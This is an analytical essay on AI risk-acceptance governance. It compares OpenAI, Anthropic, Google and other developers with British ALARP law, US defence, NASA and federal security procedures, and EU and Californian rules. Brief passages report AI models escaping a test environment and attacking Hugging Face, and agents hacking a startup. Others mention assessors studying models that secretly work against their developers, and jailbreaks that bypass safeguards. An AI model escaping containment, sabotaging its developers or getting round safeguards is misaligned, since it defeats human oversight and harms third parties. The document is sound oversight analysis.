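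When a hazard is new and no good practice exists, HSE's rules require the company to assess its options from first principles. New standards can also come from several sources. HSE would consider guidance from a trade body if safety professionals had generally accepted it, so the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports might eventually qualify. Letting the companies write the standard for their own conduct would be an obvious danger. HSE's rule that a practice is not acceptable merely because it is universal offers some protection, provided that an independent body applies the rule.

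#### No regulator to test the claim

ALARP works in Britain partly because regulators and courts can reject a company's claim to have met it. HSE can reject a safety case or order a company to stop a dangerous activity, and ignoring such an order is a crime. Its prosecutions led to over 300 convictions in 2024/25. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences of up to two years. The specialist nuclear regulator, ONR, has its own detailed guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

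HSE is developing an approach to AI, but the work it describes concerns the industries it already regulates and the use of AI with machinery. If a frontier developer voluntarily adopted ALARP, its own staff would decide which safeguards cost too much, so "grossly disproportionate" could become as flexible as "acceptable". The company could also cite ALARP to make an ordinary commercial decision look like compliance with a demanding legal standard.

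This is the most serious objection, because the burden of proof depends on inspectors and courts to enforce it. A developer could still apply part of the ALARP standard by publishing the main safeguards it considered and rejected, with the cost and expected benefit of each. Costs, such as the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, are often easier to establish than benefits. In the example of the £20 million monitoring layer, the company would have to disclose that it had assumed a 1 per cent chance of the extreme case. Critics who thought 3 per cent more realistic could then show that the company's own method required it to install the layer.

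## Who accepts the risk at AI developers

At an AI developer, the company's own people decide whether a safeguard would cost too much, whereas in Britain an inspector can reject a company's claim that it would. Usually, staff test the model and propose a release, an internal group may advise, an executive decides, and a board may oversee or reverse the decision.

An outsider can judge such an arrangement by asking whether the company says who decides, whether greater risks need more senior approval, whether whoever decides is independent of the pressure to launch, and whether anyone else can refuse to accept the risk. The table applies these tests to seven developers. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025 and may not match what they do now.

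| Developer | Who accepts the risk | Higher authority for greater risk? | Independent of launch pressure? | Who else can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee | No | No | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | No | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in that case |
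| Google | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated |
| Meta | A leadership team | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Higher-risk models need further review | No | Not stated |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Yes, above a critical capability threshold | No | Not stated |
| xAI | Not named; "risk owners" manage particular risks | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated |

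Amazon has the clearest rule for reporting dangerous models to senior management. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testers report it to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice-president whose team built it. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. The chief security officer and the lawyers have less reason than the vice-president to want a launch, but Amazon doesn't give either a veto.

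### OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI had built the pathogen model from the earlier examples. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff would compile a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would use it to judge whether the model had reached a threshold. Staff would then write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the residual risk. If the SAG was confident in the protections, it would recommend release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, would make the final decision and accept the residual risk.

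This rule makes it clear who is responsible. But it is the same for a model that barely reaches the High threshold and for one that reaches Critical, and OpenAI sets no minimum seniority for the designee.

The SAG depends heavily on the executives it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. A member who often advised against releases could lose the seat within a year. The executives can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". When the group asks for more work, it is supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

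The group still has some influence. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. OpenAI also promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, except for highly sensitive details. A chief executive who overruled the group would probably have to defend that choice to employees.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, she said the committee can also halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time, so on paper someone outside management can block a release.

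However, the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a release. If the committee learned of a problem with the pathogen model a week after launch, it could have the service shut down, but a novice might already have the answers.

To comply with European law, the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework also gives "systemic risk oversight" to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether these directors can block a release, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. The directors and the Safety and Security Committee both receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

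### OpenAI's safety staff in 2026

The SAG relies on evidence that other staff prepare, and in 2026 OpenAI reorganised some of those staff. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disbanded the team weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

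OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. It told Constantin that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different subjects, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

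Constantin wrote that no single team now "holds the whole picture". Without such a team, two specialists assessing a model that was dangerous in both biology and cybersecurity could each find their own part of the risk acceptable without anyone considering the total. A manager they both report to could prevent this. The SAG could still prevent it too, since neither account describes any change to its role. The evidence is too limited to show that OpenAI's assessments got worse.

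Safety requirements did hold up work that summer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements. Her remark shows that the company enforced a standard against its own researchers, but not whether the chief executive could have waived it.

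The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include its planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 November OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to release. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may review the determinations made in that process. This sounds less firm than the 2025 framework, under which the SAG assesses every covered deployment. A rewritten framework could settle whether the SAG's review is still compulsory.

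### Anthropic

At Anthropic, experts on each kind of risk draft the Risk Report, and a separate group of employees looks for gaps and weak methods. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. Anthropic shares their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after both officers have approved the report.

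Requiring two people to approve the report offers some protection, but the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer is an employee, and Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder, so the second approval came from someone with a stake in the company's success.

The officer has several other duties that can conflict with one another. He or she approves decisions about particular models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and handles reports that the company has broken it. If Anthropic had built the pathogen model, one person could approve its release, settle the meaning of the clause that permitted it, and receive an employee's complaint about both. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting employees complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and by requiring that they be able to take complaints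 about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

The rule on marginal risk, which brings in the board and the Trust, is the only one in the policy that requires a higher authority to approve a Risk Report. Whether it applies depends on the type of argument in the report, not the size of the risk. The chief executive and the officer could alone approve a report concluding that the pathogen model was very dangerous but worth releasing for its help with vaccines. A report that found a smaller risk but relied mainly on competitors' weak safeguards would have to go to the board and the Trust.

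The rule also gives executives a reason to play down marginal risk, because doing so in a report avoids the extra approvals. Whether marginal risk played a "major" role is a matter of judgment, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy.

Anthropic gave the Trust more power in April 2026. According to Anthropic's version history, version 3.2 lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings. Previously, the company only had to consult the Trust about reviewers, and it had to obtain a full outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that a safety researcher would need.

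These changes matter because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but would otherwise depend on its executives for information. With an outside review of the pathogen model, they could challenge the company's estimate, but they still couldn't stop an ordinary release. Under version 3.0, reviewers should comment within 30 days of receiving the report, by which time customers might already be using the model. The Trust could respond indirectly through its influence over who sits on the board, but this would be slow.

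Anthropic separates applying the rules from changing them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's chief executive could therefore weaken an inconvenient safeguard requirement and then approve the release, unless the board intervened.

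### Google

Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the residual risk before an external release. For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, it must also approve high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security systems. After release, staff must send it any material update to the safety case. These are sensible points at which to require a decision, but Google doesn't identify the function. It says only that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities at every level of the organisation.

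The earlier version 2.0, from February 2025, named three bodies that might approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. One or more of them may still make the decision. But an outsider reading the current version can't tell whether the pathogen model would go to safety researchers, to lawyers or to the executives responsible for the product, or whether a more dangerous model would go to someone else.

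Google may want the freedom to reorganise without rewriting its framework. It could keep that freedom by naming the current body in each model's safety report.

### Whether executives should decide

Executives are in some ways well placed to accept the risk. They can delay a product, pay for better safeguards and answer to the board if the decision goes wrong. They also see what would be lost by refusing a model. A committee responsible only for safety would share the blame if a model helped cause an epidemic but get no credit if it helped produce a vaccine, so it might refuse a model whose benefits far outweighed its risks. At Microsoft, the recommendation executives receive has to argue that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk.

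Executives have sometimes held back despite the drawbacks, as OpenAI says it did with its September pause. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to a December 2026 report by the Greek outlet InfoCom. These cases show that executives don't always choose speed. They are weaker evidence about whether executives weigh speed against risk correctly, because the public hears about the pauses but rarely about proposed pauses that executives rejected.

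The main objection is that the company gains from a release while outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release earns the developer $5 billion a year and carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, twice the earnings. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion and the epidemic would bankrupt it, their expected loss is only $1 billion a year, and the release looks profitable to them. Benefits to customers might justify the release for society too, but the owners would want it either way.

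Executives care about more than profit, and in a disaster they would also lose their reputations and perhaps their freedom to operate. This probably makes them more careful, but it doesn't give the people who might catch the disease any say in the decision. The executives are accountable mostly to a board that those people did not appoint.

Under a better arrangement, executives could refuse any release on their own but would need a second body's agreement to accept the gravest risks. They could still approve an update that added little danger, but for the pathogen model they would have to persuade people who gain nothing from the launch. If the second body refused, it could give written reasons so that the company knew which safeguard to improve. Limiting its veto to severe risks would also reduce the danger of excessive caution. Anthropic already has such a requirement for marginal risk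 and would only have to tie it to the amount of residual risk.

The second body would need evidence that didn't come only from the executives. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's published reports, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they don't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

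None of the published terms gives the assessors a right to stop a release. OpenAI's planned Frontier Risk Council, a group of experienced cyber defenders that Bloomberg Government reported on in December 2025, is also advisory. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed to be the second body because it can already halt a release. It lacks only a rule that the company must ask it first.

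## Named risk-acceptance authorities in defence, spaceflight and information security

Most AI developers have no rule requiring more senior people to accept graver risks, but such rules are routine in parts of the US government. The Department of Defense requires a higher-ranking official to sign for a larger risk. NASA also requires agreement from independent specialists and from representatives of the people in danger. Federal agencies give their computer systems permission to operate and can later withdraw it. NASA's history shows that formal procedures can fail, because its managers had come to treat the hazard that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an accepted risk.

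### The defence matrix

Engineers using the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level for the accident it could cause. The two ratings together determine whether the risk is High, Serious, Medium or Low. This description follows the 2012 edition, which the department has since amended.

An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause one death, a permanent total disability, significant irreversible environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. Critical accidents include those that could put at least three people in hospital or cost $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss a day of work, and Negligible covers anything less severe. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix gives suggested figures for them.

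| Probability over the life of an item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

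The resulting level determines who must accept the risk before the hazard can endanger people, equipment or the environment. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, assigns the levels as follows:

- High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a whole military service or defence agency, or to the Defense Acquisition Executive above them.
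- Serious risks go to an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes.
- Medium and Low risks stay with the manager of the individual programme.

A representative of the system's users, equivalent in rank to the acceptance authority, must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, reported that the Pentagon was reorganising its program executive offices under "portfolio acquisition executives". The Air Force changed its program executive officers' title to portfolio acquisition executive on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

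The matrix determines who may accept a risk but not how much risk is too much. The standard defines acceptable risk as what the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", which is as circular as Google's "acceptable level". Even a High risk can be accepted if the right executive signs. The matrix's advantage over a rule like OpenAI's, which has the chief executive or a designee accept risks of every size, is that a manager under deadline pressure can't approve the most serious ones.

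Local rules can weaken this protection. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a supplement for one test centre, allows the centre's commander to approve High risks without consulting anyone outside the centre. Higher safety offices learn of the decision up to five working days later. A commander who knows the test equipment well may be the best judge of its hazards, but is also responsible for the test schedule.

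### How one step changes the signatory

Suppose a military service bought the pathogen model from the earlier examples, and its engineers used the matrix to rate the risk that someone would carry out an attack with the model's help. An attack could kill at least one person, so they would rate its severity Catastrophic. If they put the chance of an attack during the model's service life at 1 in 2,000, the probability would be Remote and the risk Serious. A program executive officer could accept the risk if a user representative of equivalent rank concurred.

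Then a tester finds a universal jailbreak, and the engineers raise their estimate to 1 in 500. This raises the probability to Occasional and the risk to High, so the decision moves up to the component acquisition executive. The possible attack is no worse than before, but the programme now has to convince someone more senior, who oversees many other programmes and can more easily accept a delay to this one.

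This makes the boundary between Remote and Occasional very important, but nobody can estimate the chance of misuse precisely enough to say which side of 1 in 1,000 it falls on. An engineer who wanted an easier approval could choose 1 in 1,100 over 1 in 900. An estimate below 1 in a million would even let the programme manager decide without the users' concurrence. A developer that adopted the matrix could reduce this temptation by sending a risk to the higher authority whenever the range of credible estimates crossed a boundary.

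The matrix is also too coarse in places. In the invented figures used earlier, the pathogen model adds 0.08 successful attacks a year with safeguards and 0.8 without them, which means the chance of at least one additional attack in a year is roughly 8 per cent and 55 per cent respectively. Both risks are High and need the same signature. The Remote level is even wider, with an upper limit a thousand times its lower one.

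Severity is a bigger problem because the top category starts so low. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while one death or a $10 million loss is Catastrophic in the defence matrix. An accident that kills one mechanic and an epidemic that kills a million people would need acceptance by the same authority if they were equally likely. The financial limits of the categories rise tenfold at each step, so on the same pattern $1 billion would start a new category two steps above the present top. An AI developer would have to adapt the matrix, which the department allows programmes to do with formal approval.

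The developer would also have to decide what counts as an "item". An attack would almost always be rated Improbable if the item is a single conversation, but might be rated Probable if it is all of the model's conversations in a year. The sensible choice is the whole deployment, because that is what the company decides to release.

The defence standard covers accidents. It defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional" harm, which excludes a deliberate attack with a pathogen. The definition better fits some misalignment risks, such as a model deleting important data while trying to finish a task.

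### NASA's separate approvals

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one person accountable for each decision to accept a risk, so that responsibility isn't spread across a committee. That person is usually the manager of the project or other unit concerned. Managers can delegate the work, but they remain accountable for the outcome.

But they can't accept a safety risk on their own. A technical authority, a specialist in engineering, safety or health with formally delegated powers, has to agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager is entitled to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, archived in 2008, give the principle behind this division as "an individual cannot grade his or her own work".

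Suppose a project manager wants to launch a crew in a spacecraft with a valve that failed one of its tests. If the technical authority objects, the decision goes up one level of management. If the authority agrees, the manager must still report the acceptance one level up, so that someone can track the total risk from many such decisions. Because the valve endangers astronauts, their official spokesperson and their chain of supervisors must also formally consent on their behalf. If the spacecraft could fall on a town, NASA's Administrator would consent for the public.

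The manager signs a form that records the justification for acceptance, the assumptions behind it, the total risk and the criteria used. The project must also set an interval for reviewing those assumptions. The justification must include a finding that staff have done everything practical to remove or reduce the risk, a requirement that resembles the ALARP duty.

NASA applies these requirements even to decisions that nobody calls risk acceptance. Relaxing a safety requirement counts as risk acceptance, and cancelling a planned test or moving to the next stage of a project can too. AI developers make many such decisions. Under NASA's approach, a company that shortened its red-teaming to meet a launch date would need a signed explanation of why the additional uncertainty was acceptable.

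NASA also covers deliberate attacks. Because their frequency is hard to estimate, NASA recommends estimating the chance that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, which it calls conditional likelihood. In the pathogen example, each serious attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model, 0.14 per cent with the protected model and 0.5 per cent with the unprotected one. Reviewers can discuss those figures without agreeing on whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000, but they would still need the number of attempts to estimate the total risk.

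### Permission to operate a federal computer system

US federal agencies use a similar procedure for information security. *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it. A system needs a valid authorization to start or continue operating, according to NIST's FAQ on the procedure.

A senior "authorizing official" decides whether a system may operate. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes this person as someone who can "formally assume responsibility" for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer has this role. The official reviews the system's security plan, the assessment results and a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses.

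ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, a reference page on the federal security control for authorizations, includes the requirement that the official who authorises a system explicitly accept its risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. An agency whose database holds citizens' medical records must therefore consider the harm a breach would do to others as well as to itself.

The official can also attach conditions, such as limiting who may use the system or requiring a repair by a certain date. An authorization may have an expiry date, or the agency may renew it through continuous monitoring. If staff break the conditions, the official can withdraw the authorization, and the system has to stop.

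An authorizing official might allow 300 vetted laboratories to use the pathogen model for six months, provided that account monitoring keeps working. If the monitoring fails, the laboratories lose access until the official approves a repair. Even if nothing fails, the developer has to justify continuing after six months, which would keep an interim arrangement from becoming permanent by default.

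One agency can also rely on another's evidence. Rise8's guide to the NIST rules describes an "authorization to use", in which an organisation accepts the information in the authorization package for a system that a federal body has already authorised. The organisation doesn't have to repeat all the tests, but it makes its own decision about the risk.

### How foam loss became an accepted risk

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Less than 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and struck the left wing, making a hole in the panels that protected the wing from heat. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the point where the tank was attached to the shuttle's nose. Hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth on 1 February, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

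Before the Columbia accident, NASA knew that the shuttle's external tank shed foam. Its engineers had designed the shuttle on the basis that debris must not hit it, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that no mission had met the debris requirements. According to the board's findings, collected in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, foam loss initially raised serious safety concerns. Over time, NASA staff began to call it "in-family", meaning within their previous experience, or an "accepted risk", and treated the damage mainly as something to repair between flights.

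The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the left bipod ramp lost foam on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The shuttle had returned safely every time, and people came to see this as evidence that the next loss would be harmless too. The board called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which each safe landing made it easier to accept a departure from the original rule, although engineers didn't fully understand why the foam came off.

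The safe landings were weak evidence that foam loss was harmless. The board knew of six flights before Columbia's last that had lost bipod foam. Even if each loss had carried a 1-in-5 chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been about a 1-in-4 chance that all six flights landed safely. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating the absence of an epidemic as proof that known jailbreaks of their models are harmless, when perhaps very few people have seriously tried to use them.

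In October 2002, bipod foam hit a booster rocket on another shuttle, Atlantis. Managers had classified earlier bipod foam losses as in-flight anomalies, NASA's formal category for problems during a mission, but this time they asked for an analysis of the cause without classifying the event that way. They approved another launch in November, and Columbia took off before engineers had finished the analysis. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who had seen film of foam hitting the shuttle wanted images of its wing, but managers did not obtain them.

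NASA's poor safety culture is the usual explanation for the accident, and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's conclusion that culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". The history also shows a specific fault in how NASA accepted the risk. NASA kept the label "accepted risk" after the evidence no longer supported it, and nobody had to justify the label again when more foam was lost.

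### Compared with AI developers

| | US defence | NASA | Federal information security | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | An official whose rank depends on the risk level | The accountable manager | The authorizing official | Usually senior executives |
| Who else must agree | The users' representative, for High and Serious risks | A technical authority, and a representative of the people in danger | Nobody, as a general rule | Usually nobody |
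| What reopens the decision | New evidence about the risk or a change to the system | A scheduled review of the assumptions | Expiry, a significant change or broken conditions | Seldom stated in advance |
| What record remains | A hazard database and supporting documents, kept for the system's life | A signed form with the case and its assumptions | A decision document with its conditions | Internal reports, and often a public system card |

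An AI developer could copy the defence rule on rank quite easily. A head of safety might accept Low and Medium risks and the chief executive Serious ones, while High risks would need the board's approval. However, the defence executive who signs for a High risk is a public official with no financial stake in the product, while a company's directors have a duty to an organisation that earns money from the release.

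The consent of the people exposed is harder to copy. Astronauts can study their spacecraft and refuse to fly, but the potential victims of an epidemic have no similar choice, and most may never have heard of the model. NASA's solution for the public is imperfect too, because the Administrator runs the agency that wants to launch. But the Administrator is appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which gives voters some indirect influence. No one at an AI developer represents the public in this way. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, but no public body appoints its members. For a pathogen model, a public health agency would be a more natural representative, and the developer could voluntarily seek its agreement.

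Frequent updates make it difficult to decide when a risk acceptance should expire. Under the Pentagon's policy, an acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration and use, according to slides from a 2012 event of NDIA, a defence industry association. An AI company that changed its classifiers every week might have to accept the same risk 50 times a year, and the executives would soon stop reading the forms. Cloud providers that serve federal agencies have a more workable rule, under which they describe in advance which types of change would affect the risk, and routine changes don't require a new authorization. For the pathogen model, a developer might list a new tool, a wider group of customers and any reduction in monitoring as changes that end the acceptance.

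Anyone can read about a model's tests and safeguards in its system card, whereas a weapon's hazard database is normally available only to the government and its contractors. But a system card reports the evidence for a decision and doesn't have to record who accepted which residual risk, or on what assumptions. OpenAI has committed to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. Adding the name of the person who accepted the risk would bring that record close to the form NASA uses.

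### The danger of paper assurance

Signatures can make an operation look safe without making it safer, much like the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues fear from AI safety cases. The Columbia accident is strong evidence for this objection because NASA had formal reviews and signed approvals at the time. NASA told investigators in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *CAIB Report Vol. 1 Chapter 7* that this did not match reality, and found that shuttle safety staff had "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

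Requiring more senior signatures could make this worse. A chief executive who receives 40 risk forms before a launch will rely on the summaries staff attach to them. Staff may feel that the chief executive has taken responsibility, and so check their own estimates less carefully. A rule that sends High risks to more senior officials also gives a busy team a reason to rate its risk as only Serious.

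Defenders of formal acceptance can reply that NASA failed partly because it demanded too little of the people who signed. The board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA's current rules require a recorded case, stated assumptions and a date for reviewing them, as well as a signature. If managers had had to write down why bipod foam could not seriously damage a shuttle, they would probably have found little analysis to cite. The strike on Atlantis would then have been an obvious reason to reopen the question.

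This reply is plausible but hard to prove, because it relies on hindsight about one accident. A determined manager can also fill in a longer form as carelessly as a short one. The independent specialist matters more than the form, because someone outside the project can refuse to agree when the reasons are poor. AI developers mostly have the forms already, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release by refusing to agree.

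A written assumption is still useful if later evidence can contradict it. For the pathogen model, the executive might sign a statement that no more than 10 per cent of serious attackers will obtain a working bypass. If someone then posts a universal jailbreak online, the company's staff can point out that the statement is no longer true, and the executive has to withdraw the model or explain in writing why the larger risk is acceptable.

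## What the law requires of an acceptance decision

In the European Union, some AI developers now have a legal reason to write down why they accept a risk and what would undermine that decision. The detailed rules are in a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. Neither the EU code nor the state laws set an acceptable level of risk. The code requires developers to set one themselves, while the state laws mainly require them to disclose how they make decisions and follow what they publish.

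### What is binding in the EU

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. These companies must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure their models and report serious incidents.

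These duties are binding, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may use other appropriate means to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Commission can request information, obtain access to models and recall a model, which would reverse the company's decision to accept a risk.

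### The Code's acceptance rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

A developer that signs the Code must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do. It must explain and justify how it will use these tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must settle all this in its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it will usually have seen most of the test results, so the deadline doesn't fully prevent it from choosing a standard to fit them.

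The tiers resemble the capability thresholds that companies already use. On their own, they would leave the same gap as the Seoul commitments, because the pathogen model stays in its tier however good its safeguards become. The Code partly closes this gap by also requiring a decision about the risk itself, including the total across all categories, which company frameworks mostly leave out. But the developer still chooses the criterion, and it can estimate the probability and severity of each harm in words such as "moderate" rather than numbers.

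The decision must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests did not draw out everything it can do, or people get around the safeguards.

Suppose the pathogen model's developer would accept at most 0.1 additional successful attacks a year. In the invented figures used earlier, the model adds 0.08 if the safeguards work as well as they did in testing, so it passes. If someone posts a bypass online and the developer takes a month to fix it, the model adds about 0.13 that year and fails. A developer that assumed it could fix the bypass within a week would get about 0.09 and could go ahead. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate", which doesn't specify whether to assume a week or a month.

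A developer must find a model's risks acceptable before developing it further, using it internally or releasing it. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. These requirements are binding, but the developer chooses the limit for acceptable risk.

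#### Written reasons

The developer must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins used;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments.

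It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, which roughly means comparing residual risk to inherent risk.

If the pathogen model's developer had listed the publication of a universal jailbreak as such a condition and one was published, the developer would have to reassess the risk and update its report. The acceptance wouldn't lapse automatically. The developer would have "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and the model could stay in service unless the developer found the risk unacceptable. The Code is stricter about changes the developer makes deliberately. If a change would undermine the justification, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing it.

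The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on the market. The developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies its reasons for acceptance immediately. The developer doesn't need the Office's approval, so the Office may first read those reasons when customers are already using the model.

#### Responsibility

The Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that these processes work. A large developer can meet this requirement partly by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This would give someone senior some independence from the pressure to launch. But the Code doesn't require that executive or the committee to agree to a release, and it lets each company choose its acceptance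 authority.

### What the Code changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework keeps the "sufficiently minimize" standard from its 2025 Preparedness Framework and adds acceptable levels of risk, safety margins and a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold". The wording of these additions is so close to the Code's that they almost certainly came from it.

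Some of OpenAI's new commitments are weaker than the Code's rules. For its most capable models, the Code requires an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and it won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially" changed. The Code also requires a margin that accounts for people circumventing safeguards, but OpenAI's one example of a margin doesn't cover this.

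The Code and OpenAI also differ on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The Code requires capability tiers for this risk, as it does for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it leaves OpenAI without a published standard for accepting the risk.

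The Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of what OpenAI does under the Code, and the AI Office is entitled to see the full version. OpenAI may therefore have given the regulator details that the public document lacks.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they review "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't require the framework to set a limit on residual risk.

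The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures, like the nearly identical ones in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, do not limit how likely such an incident may be.

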